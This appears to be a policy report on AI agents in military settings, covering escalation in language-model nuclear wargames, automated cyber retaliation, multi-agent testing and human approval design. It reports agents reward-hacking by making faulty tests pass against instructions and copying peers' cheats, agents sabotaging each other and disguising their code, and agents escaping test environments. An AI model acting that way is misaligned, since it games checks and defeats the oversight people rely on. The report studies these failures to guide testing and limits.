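In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose even a minimal concession. When one model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated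 only a quarter of the time.

The outcome depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about the defence of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain part of the difference. But the difference is consistent with the feedback calculation, in which growth depends on both sides' multipliers, so testing one side's system alone cannot show whether escalation will grow.

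GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

There are good reasons to discount the 95 per cent figure. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and enough territory won the game, so the rules rewarded any multiplier above 1. The game also included random accidents, all of which made an action more extreme. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, there were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The post also reports that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

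Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between language models provide data on the models but little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. That is a strong objection to using such games in place of human wargames, but an army that plans to use the models needs data on them. Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and much less of it explains how to accept a defeat or end a war.

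#### How stable the advice is

Models escalate less when they answer single questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, and threatening or using them in 8 to 23 per cent. But when the researchers asked a model the same question five times, all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

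A feedback loop that usually fades can still be dangerous if the reactions vary in strength. Suppose each exchange is equally likely to multiply their strength by 1.6 or by 0.6. After thirty exchanges, a typical sequence has fallen to about half its starting strength, but about one in 47 has grown more than a hundredfold, so ten test runs would probably include no such case.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate, and the rules made launching the surest way to win. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. An instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction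 to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, produced 37 per cent. Several other models recommended a launch almost every time in any language. Allies who ask the same model the same question in different languages could therefore get opposite advice.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments and may behave differently, but the practical lesson about advice is less likely to become outdated. A staff that consults a model in a crisis should ask the same question several times, changing details that should not affect the answer, and show the commander how much the answers vary.

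None of these experiments connected a model to a working defence system, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that act on their own.

### Attack and defence in computer networks

Cyber operations resemble the stock market more than missile warfare does. An automated attack or block costs little, takes effect in a fraction of a second and can be repeated thousands of times. SIPRI's scenario, in which an attacking agent and a defending agent drive each other to greater aggression, is therefore more plausible than a flash war between missile batteries.

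That spiral can develop only if the defender is allowed to strike back by acting on computers that belong to someone else. The blocks planned for IRON, the US Army's network-defence system, protect the Army's own network and do no damage to the attacker's. An attacking agent may respond to a block by trying a more aggressive method, but it has no counterattack to answer.

SIPRI also assumes that the agents learn from the conflict which methods work. This could happen slowly even if an agent learns nothing during an exchange. Army Cyber Command's operators retrain their agents between tasks. If they judge an agent only by how quickly it stops intrusions, they might gradually train it to respond more harshly without intending to.

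The US Army is also planning autonomous hacking agents that can attack. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents about the programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE. According to one document, it is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or completely. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI such a mandate was "incredibly dangerous".

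According to public records that Stanciuc examined, the tool must work "with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which aren't connected to outside networks. The Army picked one of 65 proposals on 8 October 2026 and planned a prototype for around 23 November. In an example from the Army's slides, the software starts on one laptop and copies itself over the local network to a tablet, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. If every copy made three more, the tenth generation would have 59,049 copies.

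As long as a person orders each mission, ECHOTRIBBLE would be a deliberate attack, and the automatic exchange would end with the opponent's reply unless an American system also reacted automatically. A full loop would require one side to connect such a tool to its intrusion alarms. A separate problem is that a commander who wants to end the exchange cannot send the tool an order to stop when it is inside an air-gapped network.

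Automatic retaliation in networks is also easy to misdirect. Attackers often work through computers they have taken over, so a counterattack might hit a hospital in a neutral country. A third party could fake an attack to set two rivals against each other. The original attack may even be unintentional, as it was when an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face.

### When automation gives people more time

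Automation can also calm a crisis. If a defence system blocks an intrusion within a second and holds the block for an hour, the commander has that hour to find out who was responsible. Without the block, she would have to decide how to respond while losing one computer after another. Leaders whose missile defences have stopped an attack also face less pressure to hit back at once. Software can check a warning against many sources faster than a tired staff can, which gives people longer to consider what remains uncertain.

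Rivera and colleagues cite research in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use, though they acknowledge the view that AI decides less emotionally than people do. Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a model would lack that restraint. Time pressure can also affect a model that does not panic, as GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines shows.

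The argument about time is stronger than the one about panic, and it applies best to systems that protect their own side without harming the other. The LessWrong post goes further and suggests AI that could veto or moderate a human decision to escalate but could never start or intensify anything. Physical defences are a harder case because an interceptor can gain time by destroying an incoming missile, but it can also hit an airliner or a manned aircraft and create the crisis it was supposed to prevent.

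### Setting limits in advance

The most effective limit is to rule out automatic retaliation. A system may still stop an attack at its own side's boundary, but a person must approve anything that damages the opponent's forces or computers in return. This sets one side's multiplier for automatic retaliation to zero, so the product of the two sides' multipliers is zero whatever the opponent has chosen. The drawback is that an attack from a known server may continue until someone approves a strike on that server.

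Some systems still have to act against an opponent automatically, such as a gun that shoots down drones or a jammer that disrupts their radio links. An armed force can cap the size of each response these systems make. In a hypothetical exchange, two systems take turns disabling each other's radio links. The first disables 10, and each reply disables 1.2 times as many as the attack before it, so the ninth reply disables more than 50. If one side never disables more than 50 at once, the opponent's replies level off at 60. But at one reply a second, the capped side would still disable 1,500 links a minute, so it also needs a limit on the total. The force might allow 200 an hour, after which its system would only protect its own links until a person renewed the allowance.

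Delays slow the loop of automatic replies between opposing systems. If a system waits one second before its first reply and doubles the wait each time, its first ten replies take about 17 minutes instead of a few seconds. A gun facing an incoming missile cannot wait, and a delay does not slow an opponent who attacks without waiting for replies. Delays suit actions that can wait, such as disabling a server that has already been blocked.

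Geographic limits keep an automatic response away from places where a mistake would be most serious. A base's anti-drone gun can be restricted to targets within two kilometres and prevented from firing across a border or towards a neighbouring unit. In a network, the location of an address is a poor guide, so the limit should be a list of machines the system may affect. Such a list is most important for software that copies itself. NotPetya, malware that Russia's military aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world. An agent sent into an air-gapped network should carry its list, a maximum number of copies and a time when all copies delete themselves.

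These limits need protection against deception. An opponent who discovers a threshold can stay just below it, or cross it on purpose to provoke a response. A force can announce that it never retaliates automatically while keeping its thresholds secret. It can also require two independent sensors to agree before an automatic action. Patriot batteries that shared tracks, for example, were not independent.

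Opponents can exploit one-sided restraint, though agreements between rivals might reduce this risk. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that it would hold back and took advantage of it. People can avoid this by deciding to respond forcefully later, after they have checked what happened. A circuit breaker should also separate protection from retaliation. If automatic responses exceed a set number in a minute, it should stop those that reach the opponent and leave the side's own protection running, because shutting down the whole defence would encourage another attack.

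Commanders will want to loosen the limits in a crisis, as the players in RAND's game did. The software should therefore require a named officer to approve any looser limit, and return to the stricter one after a few hours unless that officer renews the approval.

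## Testing AI agents together before they are used

Limits on requests, orders and automatic responses work only if the connected systems react to them as the engineers expect. For example, a cap on retries fails if an agent rewords its request and the server counts it as a new one. Engineers can find such faults in advance only by running the systems together, because an agent's behaviour depends on its inputs, which in a group include other agents' outputs.

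### Agents that change in company

The most direct evidence comes from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Most of the agents were built on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected one wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. Agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

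When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could open a record of their teammates' work that contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94 per cent cheated. The example explains only part of this difference, because the team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 agents (44 per cent) to cheat when they had no teammate's work to copy. When Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the first one raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent. A test of one agent without the record would have missed this large effect.

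Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the record, but 82 per cent did when it was already marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on the other. The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they show how cheating can spread but not how often it would start.

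Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Buyers should therefore test the exact version they plan to use rather than rely on the developer's reputation.

Suppose AI agents file inspection reports on military trucks, and a program accepts any report with every box filled in. One agent fills in the box for a part it could not check. If other agents can read that accepted report, they may do the same. The commander's records would then show every truck as fully inspected, even though some parts were never checked.

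Conflicting orders can also change how agents behave. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to convert a program on a shared server, each into a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

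The outcome depended on the model. In 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98 per cent of the time, in some cases after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. Anthropic designed the orders to conflict, so the experiment cannot show how common such fights would be. But two headquarters could create the same situation by accident if they gave their agents incompatible instructions for one database.

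### How an error becomes a trusted input

In a hypothetical headquarters, a patrol reports that a bridge may be damaged. An agent that summarises reports drops the word "may", and a second agent marks the bridge as closed on the shared map. The transport agent then reroutes its trucks. A fourth agent, which estimates road conditions from traffic, detects no trucks on the bridge and reports it closed. The headquarters now has two reports that agree, but both stem from the patrol's uncertain report.

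Only the first agent made a mistake. The others received a correctly formatted entry from an authorised system, and their instructions required them to use it. Testing the transport agent alone would have correctly shown that it avoids closed bridges.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a false statement in the instructions of a group's first agent and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In groups arranged as a chain, the error spread one step at a time. When several agents repeated it to the same neighbour, each repetition made that neighbour more likely to adopt it. In a simplified form of the paper's model, if each of *m* neighbours has a chance *q* of convincing an agent, the agent adopts the error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. If *q* is 0.3, the agent adopts the error 30 per cent of the time with one such neighbour and about 66 per cent of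 the time with three, even if all three copied the same source. Every message should therefore carry its original source and any stated doubt, so that the receiving system can count original sources rather than reports.

Testers need to check both whether agents reject false reports and whether they give weight to facts that only one agent holds. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough to expose the liar. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. In another test, groups of four agents had to give weight to facts that only one member held. Mythos 5 groups were right about 85 per cent of the time and the other models' groups only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts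 was almost always right. Making agents more suspicious would help in the first test but could hurt in the second.

#### Do teams multiply errors by 17?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team design and set of tasks. They reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when team members worked separately and a program merely joined their answers together, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked the work.

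The factor of 17 is an estimate, from the text the agents produced, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not of how much more often teams failed. Single agents failed 53 per cent of the tasks, teams with a coordinator failed 54 per cent, and uncoordinated teams failed 63 per cent, or about 1.2 times as many as single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cautions against using the two factors as multipliers of the probability of failure. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the factor had no statistically significant direct effect on performance. The agents in the uncoordinated teams did not exchange messages, so their result is not evidence of an error passing from agent to agent.

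Averaged over all tasks, teams of agents did no better than a single agent, but the differences between tasks are more useful to an armed force. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Teams without one did 70 per cent worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each step depended on the last. The models date from 2025 and the largest teams had nine agents, so these percentages may not hold for newer models or larger teams. A comparison with a single agent still belongs in any test of a proposed team.

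Checking the agents' work can still be valuable. Suppose five agents each contribute one figure to a supply plan, and each figure has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, 9.6 per cent of plans will contain at least one. A checker that catches three quarters of the errors reduces this to 2.5 per cent, provided it does not tend to miss the kinds of error the agents tend to make.

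### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to make the same decision in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a software project at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their part of the work. In another experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this might have been a nuisance, but a group of copies flooded the service. Copies also share weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a message that misleads one of them can use it on all of them.

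Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice tests and found that they often picked the same wrong answer. The more accurate models were more alike in their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between a GPT model and several Claude models, but used only 46 questions. Some agreement is inevitable when a test offers few wrong answers, and these studies used exam questions rather than decisions by agents. Their results are still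 good evidence against treating agreement between models as confirmation that they are right.

If three checkers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single checker, when they always make the same errors. A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as a physical count of the tyres or the patrol's original report on the bridge. Testers can measure any checker by planting known errors and counting how many it catches.

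### How far civilian results apply to armed forces

All of these experiments used civilian tasks. The results apply most to the agents that staff build on GenAI.mil and those that work on the Army's networks, because these agents do similar office and computer work. They apply much less to software like Patriot's, which does not read written arguments from neighbouring systems.

Military conditions add opponents who plant false information, radio links that drop out, and secrets that agents are not allowed to share with each other. The false information and dropped links would probably make failures more common. Separate secret networks could make an error harder to notice but would also keep it from spreading.

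The patterns of failure found in this work are more likely to carry over to military systems than the percentages. In Vaid's networks, whether cheating was widespread or absent depended on the programming problem. An armed force should use this work to decide which failures to look for, then measure how often they occur in its own systems.

### A test sequence

The sequence below starts with cheap tests that can run thousands of times and ends with expensive ones that resemble real use.

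| Stage | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated partners | Run the agent against programs that imitate its partners, including late, false and missing answers | Behaviour that the imitations' authors did not foresee |
| Real partners in an isolated copy | Connect the actual systems on a closed network, with the same versions, permissions and shared servers | Faults that depend on real users or surroundings |
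| Injected faults and overload | Plant wrong entries, delay services, cut links and flood servers | Combinations nobody tried |
| Supervised trial | Give the systems a little real work, with a person approving each action | Rare failures, and errors the person does not notice |
| New test after a change | Repeat a fixed set of joint tests whenever a model, instruction, tool or permission changes | Changes that a supplier does not announce |

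In the hypothetical depot where a flock of birds stopped the tyre deliveries, simulated partners would probably not have revealed the fault, because nobody imitating the route service would have thought of the cameras. The isolated copy could have revealed it, but only if it included the drone-warning system and ran it on an equally slow server. Engineers often give a test site newer machines and less traffic than the real one, which would hide such a fault. The copy also needs to be securely isolated, since agents from several AI companies have already broken out of test environments.

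During the third stage, testers should plant one false entry, such as a stock count ten times too high, and record which systems act on it, how long it takes someone to notice, and whether the operators can find and reverse all its effects. They should then overload the shared server, remove the cause, and measure how long the service takes to recover. People should also try to mislead the agents, as twenty researchers did with the six agents in a study by Shapira and colleagues.

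The supervised trial can begin with the agents only proposing actions, so that staff can compare each proposal with what they would have done. Because staff stop the bad proposals, the trial gives little evidence of what would happen without human review. Testers should count each rejected proposal as a failure and use the isolated copy to find out what it would have led to.

Agents need to be tested together again whenever a model is replaced, even if the new model scores better on its own. One accepted cheat raised cheating to 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna but to 58 per cent with GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company. An upgrade could therefore improve or worsen how the agents treat each other. Armed forces that rent commercial models should require suppliers to announce changes and keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

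The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar progression, from single AI components to groups of components, then whole systems and teams. It advises testers to run many cheap simulations to find the conditions where the outcome is uncertain, and to save expensive tests for those conditions. If a realistic test contradicts the simulations, the simulations usually contain a wrong assumption, and testers should correct it and rerun the simulations.

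### What a clean result proves

Twenty systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. At ten minutes a trial, testing every pair 300 times would take about 13 months without a break, and testing every group of three as many times would take six and a half years. The depot's failure needed four systems, and twenty systems form 4,845 groups of four.

A single run with all twenty systems includes every pair, but it tests each system only in the state it happens to be in. If each can be either quiet or busy, there are more than a million combinations. Eight carefully chosen runs are enough to test every pair of systems in all four combinations of quiet and busy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lists this technique, combinatorial testing, among its methods. Eight runs could easily miss a failure that occurs only when four particular systems are busy at once, so testers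 should use the map of links to choose larger groups to test separately.

A long series of successful trials can also leave a serious failure rate undetected. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At 10,000 interactions a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 100 failures a day.

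For *n* clean trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that failures will average no more than one a day, the testers would need about 30,000 clean trials. If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Fixing the fault does not bring the limit back down, because the repaired system is different and needs its own trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials are ten scenarios run 30 times each, and each scenario gives the same result every time, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26 per cent. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, so the choice of scenarios matters more than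 the number of repetitions. A failure rate measured in trials also does not apply if an opponent searches for an input that causes a failure and then uses it every time.

### Agents from other developers and from opponents

An army that can build a test copy of its own depot may still be unable to copy an ally's or a supplier's systems. SIPRI's essay proposes secure, neutral test environments where agents from different developers can interact. It suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could coordinate these environments. When the essay appeared, no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behaved with those of other laboratories.

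Some of this testing needs no new institution, because anyone can rent commercial models from several companies and connect them, as Payne did in his nuclear games. But outsiders cannot rent unreleased models or see the instructions, tools and data that a defence contractor builds around a model. A neutral environment would be most useful for testing these unreleased models and contractor-built systems.

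Secrecy is the main obstacle to joint testing, because a developer will not want competitors to study its agent, and an army will not want an outside body to see its thresholds and plans. As a compromise, each party could supply a sealed copy of its agent, and the host could return only agreed results, such as the number of requests sent and the time to recovery. These results would show whether a combination of agents fails, but often not why. Allies with access to each other's secrets could share fuller records.

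Software agents are cheaper to test together than weapons are, because the tests need only servers and staff time. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants larger and better-connected open-air ranges so that it can assess air, land and sea systems together. It acknowledges gaps in its ability to test long-range attacks that depend on networks.

An opponent will not supply its agents for testing, so testers can build stand-ins that retaliate, retreat, deceive or send nonsense, and check that their own side's limits hold against all of them. If a cap on automatic responses holds whatever the stand-ins do, it will probably hold against the real opponent too. Predictions of how an exchange would end are much less reliable, because they depend on how the stand-ins behave.

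### What the Pentagon requires

The American rules on testing AI systems require much of this, but they do not cover many of the agents now in use. The binding Department of Defense manual, in force since December 2024, requires testers to evaluate AI models when integrated with other models and to consider their combined results. Testers must also describe emergent behaviour and withhold some test data from the developers. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must support ways to switch a misbehaving system off or return it to an earlier version.

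As issued, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI (which includes language models) or to reinforcement learning. The department promises to update it once test procedures for them mature. The manual also covers systems acquired through the department's formal procurement process, which probably excludes an agent that a staff officer writes on GenAI.mil.

The guidebook is not binding. It states that integration testing of autonomous systems is "necessary but not sufficient" to detect every emergent behaviour, but it leaves out business systems and decision aids that do not physically act. Language-model agents that handle supply or draft options for a commander therefore fall outside both documents. General test and security rules may still apply to these agents, but neither document requires anyone to test them together.

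In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies launched a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), they asked companies for a standard way to test vendors' AI systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the tool should test newly released models on tasks from particular missions and show whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Tests of agents working with other agents would be a natural addition.

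### What an approving official should ask for

High scores for each agent are not evidence about the connection between them. Before approving one, an official should ask the test team for:

- **A list of what they tested.** It should give the version of every model, instruction, tool and permission, and match what will go into service.
- **The groups they tested together and those they left out,** with reasons based on the map of links.
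- **The number of independent scenarios and failures.** The team should convert the upper limit on the failure rate into failures per day at wartime volume, and describe every failure, including those it has since fixed.
- **The path of a planted error.** The official needs to know how far it travelled, how long it went unnoticed and whether operators could undo its effects.
- **The results under overload,** including the recovery time and whether the stop command still worked.
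- **The checker's record against planted errors,** and whether it runs on the same model as the agents it checks.
- **A comparison with something simpler,** such as a single agent or an ordinary program. If the group does no better, there is no reason to accept the added risk.
- **The changes that cancel the approval,** and the name of the person who must report them.

Almost any system will lack some of this evidence. If the team has only 300 trials, all without a failure, the official can still approve a connection that handles 50 truck bookings a day. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about one bad booking every two days, which a clerk can correct. The same evidence would be far too weak for an agent that can block any connection on a headquarters network.

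## Deciding where people must approve, supervise or be able to stop the systems

An official who approves a connection also has to decide what people will do once it is running. The options go beyond putting a human in, on or out of the loop, because a person can approve a single action, a class of actions or a whole plan, seconds or days before anything happens.

### Five arrangements for one chain

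In a hypothetical brigade, a parts agent detects that brake parts are running out and orders 40 sets from a depot. A convoy agent then diverts a moving convoy to collect them. The trucks send their position reports through a base they were not due to pass. A network-defence agent mistakes the unfamiliar traffic for an intrusion and isolates that base's network.

The three actions leave very different amounts of time to decide. The order can wait four hours, until the depot closes. The convoy reaches its turn-off in ten minutes. A real intrusion could spread within seconds, so isolating the network helps only if it happens almost at once.

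**Approval of every action** lets a person stop any mistake before it has an effect, even a kind nobody has seen before. But it holds up harmless actions as long as dangerous ones, and it fails when requests arrive faster than people can read them or when an action cannot be delayed.

**Approval of exceptions** means that a person must approve actions that are irreversible, unusual or large, while the rest go ahead at once. Engineers can list most irreversible actions in advance, but unusual ones are harder to define because a gradual rise can escape notice, as it can with orders. A size limit has to cover an agent's total activity, as an order ceiling does. The main weakness is that nobody sees an action that the software wrongly classes as routine. In the example, the software could class isolating one small base as routine even though a convoy depends on it.

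**Advance approval** moves the decision to the planning stage. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), an essay by a retired general and the head of a defence technology company, gives the example of a commander who authorises a weapon to attack armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area. The commander also sets the confidence level the system must reach before it fires and when it must abort. For supplies, the equivalent is a budget. Advance approval takes no time during the operation, but it fails if the situation changes and the limits no longer fit, for example if refugees fill a road that was empty when an officer approved it an hour earlier.

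**Supervision with power to stop** adds no delay when all goes well, but it takes up a person's attention. The supervisor can stop an error from continuing but usually can't prevent it from starting.

**Full automation within fixed limits** is the fastest arrangement, but it prevents only what its designers thought to rule out. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that their operators could not control at all. The drones had learned from their training data to attack fuel canisters. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing all of them. Restricting the drones to one type of target did not prevent navigation errors or protect people nearby. Nobody could call the drone off, although it is unclear whether an operator with a working link would have noticed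 the error in time.

The table applies the five arrangements to the brigade's chain.

| Arrangement | Reordering parts | Rerouting the convoy | Isolating the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Works while orders are few | Works if an officer is free within ten minutes | Comes too late against a fast intrusion |
| Approval of exceptions | A clerk sees only orders far above actual use | An officer sees only routes that leave the patrolled roads | The agent isolates single computers, and a person decides about a whole base |
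| Advance approval | A weekly budget for parts | A choice of three roads that an officer checked that morning | A list of networks and a maximum time for each block |
| Supervision with power to stop | A clerk can cancel until the depot ships | An officer can turn the trucks back, at a cost in time and fuel | An operator can reconnect the base but cannot prevent the outage |
| Full automation within fixed limits | Acceptable for cheap parts below a ceiling | Sends trucks into danger if the map is wrong | Stops intrusions fastest, but may cut off a convoy that needs help |

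The agents in the chain need different kinds of human control. The parts agent can work within a weekly budget, with a clerk approving unusual orders. An officer should approve the new route, because ten minutes is long enough to review it and a wrong road could get people killed. The network-defence agent can isolate the base automatically, but the block should end after, say, five minutes unless a person extends it. This limit keeps a false alarm short and gives the operator a chance to find out about the convoy. Better still, when the officer approves the new route, the network-defence agent could automatically be notified to expect the trucks' traffic.

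### How much people can review

Suppose the agents in a headquarters raise 1,200 requests an hour and a careful review takes 90 seconds. Reviewing every request would take 30 people working without pause, and requests would still pile up because they arrive unevenly. If reviewers are to be busy only 80 per cent of the time, the headquarters needs 38 of them on duty. Staffing those posts around the clock takes about 160 people, each working 40 hours a week.

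A headquarters that receives 1,200 requests an hour and has four reviewers can carefully review 160 of them, or 13 per cent. If the commander insists that the reviewers approve all 1,200, each request gets 12 seconds, less than a seventh of the time a careful review takes.

How much the four reviewers can prevent depends on which requests they see. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 are harmful and a reviewer recognises nine out of ten harmful requests. If the reviewers pick 160 at random, they will catch between one and two harmful requests on average. If software selects the 140 riskiest requests, and these include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, they will catch eight or nine. They should use their other 20 reviews for random picks from the requests the software did not select. Those picks will include a harmful request only about once in 22 hours, but without them the reviewers would have no regular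 way of learning what the software misses.

The choice of which requests people review cannot depend on how the agents describe them, just as a server cannot trust every request marked urgent. Because units share the same reviewers, each unit also needs a limit on how many requests it may send. Otherwise one badly configured agent could fill the queue with trivial questions and hide another agent's dangerous request.

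Supervisors have to react in time as well as keep up. If each action takes two seconds and a supervisor needs twenty to react, an agent finishes ten actions before the supervisor can stop it. Five agents making the same mistake in parallel finish fifty. If a single action triggers two more, and each of those triggers two more, ten rounds contain 1,023 actions. A faster stop button wouldn't help much, because the supervisor spends most of the twenty seconds noticing the problem and working out what it is.

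It is usually better to let the agent take three actions quickly and then wait until a person has looked at them than to slow it to one action every twenty seconds, which gives up most of its speed. The number of actions allowed before each review should depend on how many wrong ones the staff can repair. If a technician takes 15 minutes to reconnect an isolated computer, two technicians need 75 minutes to reconnect ten that the agent isolated by mistake.

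### Why approval can become a formality

Even a reviewer with enough time may approve a bad request. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", because rules that require one rarely allow for how working with a machine changes a person's behaviour. Such rules also draw attention to the last step and away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* is on the opposite side of the debate but takes a similar view of the last step. It describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm what the software has already decided, and calls the operator's click a possible "ritual".

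#### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than the evidence justifies. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students missed it about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students using it followed that advice about two thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

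Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed no fire.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more experience were the most likely to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among the most experienced. This matters for armed forces that have just given AI tools to hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom have used them for less than a year.

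Bode, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, adds that automation bias gets stronger under pressure and stress. The older experiments used simple warning systems in simulated cockpits, whereas an AI agent can also give fluent reasons for its advice, which might make people trust it more or might give them something to check. The bias is well established, but its size in a headquarters is unknown because none of these studies measured how often military staff approve bad requests from AI agents.

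#### What an independent check is worth

*Human Judgment at Machine Speed* cites a retired general who recalled that the Army could deem a tank gunner ready for battle if he correctly identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards as friend or foe. Experimental algorithms scored about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. The essay asks what people protect by treating human action itself as the safety standard. The two figures may come from different tests, and such tests are weak evidence of how well a person or an algorithm would cope with smoke, camouflage or deliberate deception. Even if both figures are accurate, a person who recognises fewer vehicles correctly than the machine can still make it safer.

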